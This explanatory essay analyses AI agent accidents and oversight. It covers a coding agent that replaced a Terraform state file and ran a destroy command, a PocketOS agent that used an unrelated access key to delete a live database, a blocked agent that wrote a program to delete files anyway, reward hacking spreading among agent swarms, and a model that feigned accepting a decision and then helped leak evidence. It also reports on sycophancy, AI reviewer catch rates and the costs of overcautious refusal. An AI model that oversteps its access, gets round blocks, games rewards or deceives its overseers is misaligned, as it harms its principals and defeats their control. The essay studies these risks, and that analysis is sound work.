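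If a shop owner tells an agent to delete last year's orders, forgetting that the tax office may ask for them, the error is the owner's, because any faithful assistant would have followed the instruction. The agent makes its own error if it also deletes this year's orders.

The test is harder to apply when a person approved the agent's proposal, because they share responsibility for it, though less if the agent gave them false information about it. Many accidents also happen only because there was no safeguard, such as a limit on what the agent can access, that would have prevented the damage whoever made the mistake.

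### The DataTalks.Club database

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes how an agent deleted the systems behind his online courses on the night of 26 February 2026. He runs the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community for people who work with data, on servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). He manages the servers with Terraform, a program that builds and deletes them according to a written plan. Terraform records everything it has built in a state file.

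Grigorev decided to set up a second website in the same Terraform project as the courses. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, advised him to keep the two separate. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He was also using a new laptop and had forgotten that the state file, Terraform's record of the existing servers, was on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to build everything again. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview on a software vendor's site, he says the plan listed about a hundred items when he expected five or six. He had set the agent to act without asking permission, so it was already building them when he stopped it.

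Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the new duplicates, leave the live system alone and show him a list first. While it worked, he fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent overwrote the new state file with the old one, so Terraform's record now described the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice, and when the agent proposed finishing the job with "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything in the record, he let it run without reviewing what it would delete.

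The command deleted the database, the servers and the network. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. Grigorev did not panic at first, because AWS made a backup every night, but deleting the database had also deleted its backups. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a copy that he could not see from his own account. AWS restored the copy 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

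| Step | Who erred | What could have stopped the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Put both websites in one project | Grigorev, against the agent's advice | Separate projects or accounts |
| Left the state file on the old laptop | Grigorev | A shared copy online |
| Began building a hundred items | Grigorev, who had turned off permission requests | Approval of each plan |
| Replaced the state file | The agent | No permission to change the file |
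| Ran the destroy command | The agent proposed it and Grigorev let it run | A review of the plan, or deletion protection |
| Lost the backups | Grigorev, who had not tested a full recovery | Backups stored independently |

Grigorev blames himself, but his account suggests the agent was also at fault. He told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the live state file into that folder and then run the destroy command, because he knows what that command does. A faithful assistant told to leave the live system alone would not have done so either. Grigorev believed the state file listed only duplicates, which was true until the agent replaced it. By the test above, the agent made the decisive error, although it could do so much damage only because of Grigorev's earlier choices.

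People can cause this kind of accident without an agent. In 2017 a GitLab engineer deleted a database by hand, and GitLab's backups failed as well. Working through an agent made it easier for Grigorev to miss a step he would have recognised as dangerous if he had typed it himself.

Grigorev now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He has turned on deletion protection, stored backups separately and set up a daily test that restores a backup. The second website has its own Terraform project, but he kept both websites in one AWS account because separate accounts seemed too much work for one person. He teaches Terraform, and he thinks he is still overconfident about his skill with it.

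He doubts that blocking particular commands would help much. He mentions a post about an agent that was blocked from using a delete command and wrote a short program to delete the files instead. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates why he recommends giving agents no access to important live systems. A company can enforce that rule more easily than it can list every dangerous command.

### PocketOS and Amazon

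The agent was more clearly at fault at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent was doing a routine job in a test environment in April 2026 when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used the key to delete a storage volume that held the live database and its backups, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion took nine seconds. The hosting company later recovered the data.

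The agent went beyond its task, and no one approved the deletion. But PocketOS had left a key that could delete live data where the agent could use it, and the hosting company carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it. A key with narrower permissions would probably have helped more than better instructions.

It is harder to say who was at fault for a series of outages that hit Amazon's website and app in early 2026. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference to AI before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was a user error, which its systems had allowed to have "broader impact than it should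 have".

An earlier AWS outage, in December 2025, led to a similar dispute. The Financial Times reported that it happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Amazon blamed this outage on user error too.

Both sides could be right, because an engineer who gives an agent too much access has made an error, and the agent may then make another. An outsider would need the instructions, the permissions and a log of the agent's actions to tell the two errors apart, and Amazon has not published these. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the user. It does at least accept that one engineering team's error spread too far, which amounts to admitting that a barrier was missing.

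An Amazon engineer told Nolan anonymously that people were coming to rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". If that is common, requiring a second person's approval will prevent fewer errors than a company expects.

### The outages of November 2026

AI can also overload people by doing what they ask. In 2026 companies used AI models to search their own software for security flaws, knowing that attackers had similar tools. The models found so many flaws that staff struggled to test the fixes before installing them.

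Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at a security company, says in the article that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws exposed by Mythos, an Anthropic model.

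A run of outages then hit the United States within a week, affecting Microsoft, the FAA, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. The table draws on *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) and *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Date | What failed | Explanation given | Reported link to patches for AI-found flaws |
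|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft email | A bug introduced in July, heavy traffic and nearly 14% of capacity offline | None, and Microsoft denied that AI tools were the cause |
| 13 November | Equipment at 17 of the FAA's 22 main air traffic centres | A flood of data, possibly connected with a new router | None |
| 16 November | Chase's online banking and payments | A software bug, which an FBI official traced to that day's software release | Yes |
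| 17 November | The NSA's classified network | Scheduled maintenance | Yes |

The evidence for the last column is mostly indirect. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report. According to three unnamed people cited in that report, bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws overwhelmed their systems. A spokesperson for Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages.

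Publicly, the NSA mentioned only "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". This doesn't rule out the private explanation, because maintenance often includes installing patches. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that patching was causing some disruption but that the recent failures had different causes (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*).

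The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a more dramatic theory from a contact he would not name. According to this theory, programs that write and repair their own code were overwhelming older systems. Nobody has published evidence for it. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg that he suspected the same and doubted the companies were being fully candid, but he had no proof either.

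If the patching explanation is right, people, not the AI models, made the mistake that caused the outages. The models found real flaws, as their principals had asked, and people then installed the repairs faster than they could test them.

Suppose a bank installs 60 patches a month, and one in 1,000 breaks something important. The bank would have a failure about every 17 months. If it installed 1,200 patches a month, it would have more than one failure a month, even if its staff tested each patch as carefully as before. If rushing doubled the share of bad patches that got through, it would have more than two.

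### Bad management or an unavoidable phase?

Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the outages were a "failure of implementation". He said that an AI model finds a flaw in seconds but may not predict what else the repair will break, and that the person who approves the repair sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. On this view, companies should have improved their testing before they sped up the search for flaws.

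Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance thinks companies have to go through this phase to make their software secure. He compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He hopes the number of flaws will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. Microsoft's total fell from about 1,400 in October to just over 1,200 in November, though one month is too short to show a trend.

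Companies could still choose which flaws to fix first, though Steinhauer is probably right that they could not have avoided the flood of them, since attackers would have kept looking. Of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers had used only 1,363 by November, or about 1.4%, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in The Straits Times. This suggests that installing every patch at the same speed was a poor use of limited testing time, although it doesn't mean the other 98.6% could safely wait, because staff cannot know in advance which flaws attackers will use. Staged releases, which CrowdStrike adopted after its 2024 outage, would also help.

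Later statements have supported the patching explanation but not settled it. On 24 November Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed recent banking glitches on real-time AI cybersecurity patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). He knows more than most outsiders, but a bank would also rather blame urgent security work than poor testing.

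Unlike in aviation, the organisations that failed are mostly investigating themselves. No federal agency had published a joint account of the outages when Hanson reviewed them. The government's Cyber Safety Review Board had been empty since January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed its members. Even when it had members, it could not force companies to hand over evidence, and none of its three completed reviews dealt with an accidental outage. Two bills to create a replacement are in committee.

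### How often do agents make mistakes?

Nobody has published the rate of accidents per task for agents working on live systems. As with the earlier trading and software failures, the public hears mainly about the jobs that went badly, so we can't tell whether agents delete databases more or less often than people doing the same work.

The nearest substitute for an accident rate is data on the quality of AI-written code. Nolan cites a December 2025 analysis by CodeRabbit of 470 proposed changes to public software projects. The AI-written changes had about 1.7 times as many problems as those written by people. But reviewers could still have caught these problems, so the figure is not an accident rate. It also describes older models, and CodeRabbit sells code reviews, so it profits when people worry about AI-written code.

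CodeRabbit's David Loker also told Nolan about a near miss in which an AI assistant wrote valid-looking code based on false assumptions about the company's systems. If the company had released the code, he said, it would have taken down the database.

Most of the known losses were recoverable. Grigorev and PocketOS got their data back, and Chase's systems were disrupted only for hours. That is some evidence against expecting a disaster every time an agent errs. But Grigorev recovered his data only because AWS happened to keep a copy that he didn't know about. His own safeguards had already failed, so the small final loss is little evidence of how well they would work next time.

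### Many agents with the same rules

In those cases the trouble mostly began inside one organisation. A larger accident could happen if many people's agents reacted to the same event in the same way. We have too little data on real agents to measure this, so *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. The agents read the news, choose investments, check the risk and trade.

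Half of the simulated agents sell shares when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve a client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%. Both rules are sensible for any one client. But when prices fall sharply, many agents sell at once, which lowers prices further and triggers more sales, as a leveraged fund's forced sales do. No principal has given a bad instruction and no agent has disobeyed one, so nobody is at fault under the test for a single incident.

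Kohli found that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' own trading pushed prices down by at least 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market. That threshold rose to 1.41% when they managed 5%, and to 2.16% when they managed 15%. Managing fifteen times as much of the market made the fall about 3.5 times as large. The agents would also hold fifteen times as many shares, so their holdings would lose about 52 times as much value.

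Forced selling grew with the agents' share but did not become explosive, meaning each round of sales set off a smaller one until the selling stopped. This is largely because Kohli's model uses the square-root law of market impact, under which each extra sale moves the price less than the one before. When he assumed instead that prices moved in direct proportion to sales, and that every agent followed the automatic selling rules, the fall grew from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' share rose from 5% to 20%.

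The agents did more damage in fast crashes. Kohli replayed the share prices of 2020 with agents managing 10% of the market, and the crash was about 8.6 percentage points deeper. In a replay of 2008, when prices fell more slowly, the agents made the overall fall slightly smaller. They had sold early, then began buying again as the market calmed down.

Spreading the clients across ten equally large AI providers did not reduce market-wide selling, because the agents still followed the same risk rules. It helped only when one provider's agents acted on false information. The same false report lowered prices by 1.05% when it reached a provider serving 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal providers. Giving agents different selling thresholds, spreading their sales over five days and capping their trading on days of heavy selling worked better at reducing forced selling.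 Together these measures reduced the 1-in-100 fall by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients.

Kohli's model uses agents that follow fixed rules, not real language models. His figures for the agents' market share are scenarios, not forecasts. The model also leaves out professional traders, who might soften a crash by buying bargains or worsen it by selling ahead of the agents. The finding that forced selling does not spiral out of control is the least certain, because it depends on the square-root law holding during a wave of forced sales.

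## Would a perfectly obedient AI make large errors more likely?

Perfect obedience here means doing what the principal intends, even where the wording is sloppy. It removes the agent's own errors but not the principal's. A perfectly obedient agent would have prevented the loss at PocketOS, where nobody had asked for a deletion, but not outages caused by rushed patches, because the patches were what people had ordered.

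Whether a perfectly obedient AI makes large errors more likely depends on what it replaces. It is safer than an erratic AI, but it may be less safe than a department of people if some of them would have objected to a mistaken order.

### The argument and its sources

The case against relying on obedience has four premises:

1. AI raises what one person can do.
2. That person's judgment stays roughly as it was.
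3. Large actions used to need many people, some of whom noticed errors, delayed or refused.
4. Obedient AI does the work without them.

In the expected-loss formula, a perfectly obedient AI raises the damage D(L), leaves the error rate p the same and lowers the catch rate c. The premises of this argument come from several writers, most of whom were worried about something other than ordinary error.

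Machine learning systems often fail in situations unlike their training. In his 2018 post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be any different. Even an AI that served people faithfully could give them power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. Dai is writing about values, but the point also applies to skill, since a manager who learned the job on million-dollar decisions has had no practice with billion-dollar ones.

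The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His best-known example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials, and a few malicious people out of billions do. Bostrom also discusses accidents. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. Bostrom's remedies include much stronger policing and global government, which would give a few officials enormous leverage.

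The point about missing people comes from work on coups. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could replace them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that nobody would then be left to "refuse or slow-roll" unlawful orders. The same people can stop honest mistakes, because an official who delays a bad order gives his boss time to find the wrong figure in it.

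Schneier and Raghavan compare AI agents to the genies of folklore in their September 2026 essay *AIs as Modern Genies*. They think AI mainly changes how fast a wish comes true and "how few people have to agree". Most of the essay, though, is about the gap between what people say and what they mean, which they propose to measure with a "genie coefficient". A perfectly obedient AI would score zero, but it would still grant wishes just as fast and with just as few people agreeing. A genie that understood what King Midas meant would not have turned his daughter and his food to gold. If he wanted it to, it could still have made enough gold to wreck the kingdom's currency.

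### How often do people stop a bad order?

The argument depends on people being better than AI at refusing. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in which higher reported die rolls earned more money. Participants wrote instructions for an agent that reported the rolls for them. Some agents were people paid to comply, and others were language models. In a second game, the agents reported income for a tax that went to the Red Cross.

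Across the two games, people carried out roughly 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the user's instructions worked best at preventing cheating, while vaguer reminders about fairness often failed. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

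Cheating is easier to recognise than a mistake, but two hospital studies tested something closer to ordinary error. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one of them set out to give it before a researcher stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with Valium, which nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Both studies are small, but the large difference between their results suggests that subordinates are a good check when they understand the order and can consult each other.

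If an action needs ten people, and each independently has a 5% chance of stopping a mistaken order, at least one of them will stop it 40% of the time. Replacing all ten with obedient agents raises the share of errors that get through from 60% to 100%, an increase of two-thirds. If each person had a 20% chance, the share would rise from 11% to 100%, about ninefold. Where staff rarely object, most of the extra danger therefore comes from the added leverage rather than from losing the staff. Real colleagues may also be less independent than this example assumes, as they were in Kerviel's case.

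Organisations may also keep these people for longer than the argument assumes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If so, a bank might keep its settlement clerks and approval committees for years after agents could do the work, which would leave time to design replacements for the checks they provide. This is less reassuring about people who work alone, such as Grigorev, who had no department to provide such checks when he gave an agent control of his servers.

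### Could AI improve the principal's judgment?

An assistant that warns and forecasts might improve its users' judgment and so lower their error rate. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for this. In the study, 991 people forecast real events, and those who could consult a strong language model were about a quarter more accurate than a control group. A model that the researchers had told to be overconfident helped nearly as much in the main analysis, so some of the benefit may have come from having to think the question through.

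Good advice from an AI doesn't always improve a person's decision. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used those models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used a search engine or any other source they liked. Some of the people using the models left out important symptoms, and others did not pick the right suggestion from the conversation.

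Models also tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal quarrel with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

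*AI as Cognitive Amplifier* (An, 2025) cites research by Shan Chen and colleagues, who asked models to tell patients to switch from a brand-name drug to its generic equivalent for safety reasons, although the two are the same substance. The models complied with nearly all of these illogical requests, even though they had the information needed to spot the flaw. Compliance fell sharply when the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should recall the facts first. Sycophancy therefore depends partly on the instructions people give the model.

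An, who trains company staff to use AI, thinks it magnifies whatever judgment the user brings. In his sessions, experts gained more from it than novices did. This is one trainer's observation without a controlled comparison, but Bean's results also suggest that a model's knowledge is of limited use to someone who can't tell which part of an answer matters.

A warning also helps only if the user heeds it, and Grigorev overruled the one he got at DataTalks.Club. Overprecise people are the most likely to overrule a warning because they already feel sure. So advice probably reduces errors when the user is unsure, but does much less to prevent the confident mistakes behind the largest losses.

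### Approving each step

Most coding agents can ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

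People who approve 93% of requests may still be checking carefully, since most requests are probably fine. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, someone who rejected 7 in 100 might be catching every harmful one or none. But we have good reason to expect attention to fade. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein describes automation bias, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. For example, doctors have changed correct diagnoses to wrong ones after consulting decision software. Stein adds that greater reliability can make this worse, since each success makes the next check seem less necessary.

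Even attentive principals have trouble catching their own mistakes. Someone who believes, as Grigorev did, that a command will delete only duplicates is likely to approve it, so a useful check has to come from a person who does not share that belief.

Purcell, Köbis and colleagues tested outside observers of this kind in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (2026). In their version of the die game, false reports cost a charity money, and delegating to AI did more harm than delegating to people. They then let 300 observers pay to flag an instruction, which transferred the principal's gain to the charity. Observers flagged greedier instructions more often, whether a person or an AI was to carry them out. The flagging fully offset the extra harm from using AI.

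The result is encouraging because an organisation that lost the objectors in its chain of command could still have objectors outside it. But someone would have to let the outsiders see the instructions. They may also find a dangerous instruction harder to recognise than a greedy one in a game, as LTCM's positions looked like good business until August 1998.

### Using other AIs as checkers

A second AI can check an agent's actions without getting bored. Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a model that reviews the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a dangerous action. In tests, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. That is a useful catch rate, though the sample is small.

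However, this reviewer mainly checks whether the user authorised the action, so a mistaken order that the user clearly gave can pass. To catch the user's errors, a reviewer would have to judge whether the order made sense, which requires knowing what the company is trying to do and what losses it can tolerate.

Checkers can also pick up bad habits from the agents around them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without properly doing it. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour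 cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The agents in Vaid's study could see what their teammates did. A checker that saw only the proposed action would have less to imitate, so his findings support keeping checkers separate more than they support removing them.

Separate models can still share blind spots, which cause common-cause failures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. It is therefore worth having a second model, though adding many more may help little.

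### Letting the AI object or refuse

Anthropic and OpenAI do not aim for perfect obedience. *Claude's Constitution*, written by Askell and Carlsmith with contributions from others, describes the values Anthropic tries to train into its Claude models. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude "can voice its concerns but should nonetheless respect the wishes of the user". Anthropic does not want Claude to take actions that "could cause severe or irreversible harm in the world", even on request. When Claude declines, it should be a "transparent conscientious objector" and make clear that it isn't helping.

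Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to accept human oversight, meaning that it doesn't undermine the people entitled to stop or correct it. They say this "does not mean blind obedience, including towards Anthropic". An agent that declines to act usually leaves things as they were, while one that resists being stopped disables a safeguard. Illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's help, which acted as a check on them, and Anthropic hopes that Claude's refusal to help can serve the same purpose.

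Under OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, models should point out when a request may conflict with the user's longer-term goals, and then respect the user's decision. They should also favor actions that are easy to reverse. The document rules out whistleblowing and other attempts by models to enforce law or morality on their own initiative.

So both companies want an AI to warn about an ordinary mistake and then obey, and they reserve refusal mostly for extreme cases. A large, legal, unwise bet would probably get a warning at most. *Law-Following AI*, a paper on the design of AI agents, proposes instead that agents in government and other high-stakes settings refuse illegal acts. Such an agent should have refused to forge Kerviel's emails, but the rule would have given it no reason to refuse LTCM's trades, which were legal.

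Written rules also don't guarantee how an AI will behave. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude told a fictional chief executive that it respected his decision to release a model despite a safety concern, then helped an employee leak the evidence. The lead researcher asked who would be accountable for that. The test was artificial, but an AI that pretends to accept a decision is harder to oversee than one that openly declines.

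### The developer's leverage

Letting an AI refuse has another drawback, because its developer chooses what it will refuse and every copy of the model will refuse much the same things. Human objectors differ, and another officer in Petrov's place might have reported an attack. Suppose that at each of 1,000 hospitals, the staff have a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting an unusual but correct drug order. About 50 hospitals would reject it. If all 1,000 hospitals relied on one model, and the model was wrong about that drug, the order would be rejected at every hospital.

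This has already happened with a milder fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests and a trial with users looked good, so OpenAI released the update. These were ordinary errors of judgment, but they affected a product with about 500 million weekly users.

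OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Developer-level leverage also makes errors faster to correct, since nobody could retrain a million flattering employees in three days. Askell and Carlsmith accept that a version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, and they rank human oversight above Claude's own ethical judgment so that people can correct such flaws before they "proliferate". But somebody has to notice a flaw before it can be corrected, and excessive flattery is easier to notice than a model's slightly wrong idea of which orders are too dangerous.

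Refusals can also block drastic orders that are right. On the morning of Knight Capital's failure, the best instruction would have been to shut off the order router at once and cut off its customers. A cautious agent might have questioned such a severe action. At Knight's rate of loss, a ten-minute argument would have cost about $100 million. Askell and Carlsmith regard excessive caution as a real risk too.

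### Comparing the options

The formula can show how these options trade off, using numbers invented for illustration. A firm gives its agents 1,000 important instructions a year, of which 20 are mistaken, and each mistake that gets through costs $100,000. The agents correctly doubt 14 of the 20 bad instructions and wrongly doubt 49 of the 980 good ones. People heed half of the justified warnings. Holding an instruction for an hour costs $200 and gives the principal a 30% chance of noticing a mistake. Blocking a good instruction costs $10,000. A second person who reviews the doubtful instructions stops 80% of the bad ones and lets the good ones through.

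| What the agent does | Mistakes stopped | Loss from the rest | Cost of delay or blocking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 0% | $2.00 million | $0 | $2.00 million |
| Warns, then obeys | 35% | $1.30 million | Close to $0 | $1.30 million |
| Holds every instruction for an hour | 30% | $1.40 million | $0.20 million | $1.60 million |
| Refuses doubtful instructions | 70% | $0.60 million | $0.49 million | $1.09 million |
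| Holds doubtful instructions for a second person | 56% | $0.88 million | $0.01 million | $0.89 million |

Obedience ranks last, but the order of the other options depends on the assumptions. If the second person stopped only 10% of the bad instructions that reached them, the total would be $1.87 million, nearly as high as under obedience. The firm would then do better with an agent that only warned the principal.

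If each mistake costs $1 million and blocking a good instruction still costs $10,000, refusal becomes the cheapest option, at about $6.5 million, compared with $8.8 million for the second person and $20 million for obedience. This supports reserving refusal for severe and irreversible harm, where a mistake costs far more than wrongly blocking an instruction. It does not support refusal where blocking is just as dangerous, as it would have been at Knight. A sensible agent there would have cut off the router immediately and raised any objections afterwards, because staff could always switch it back on.
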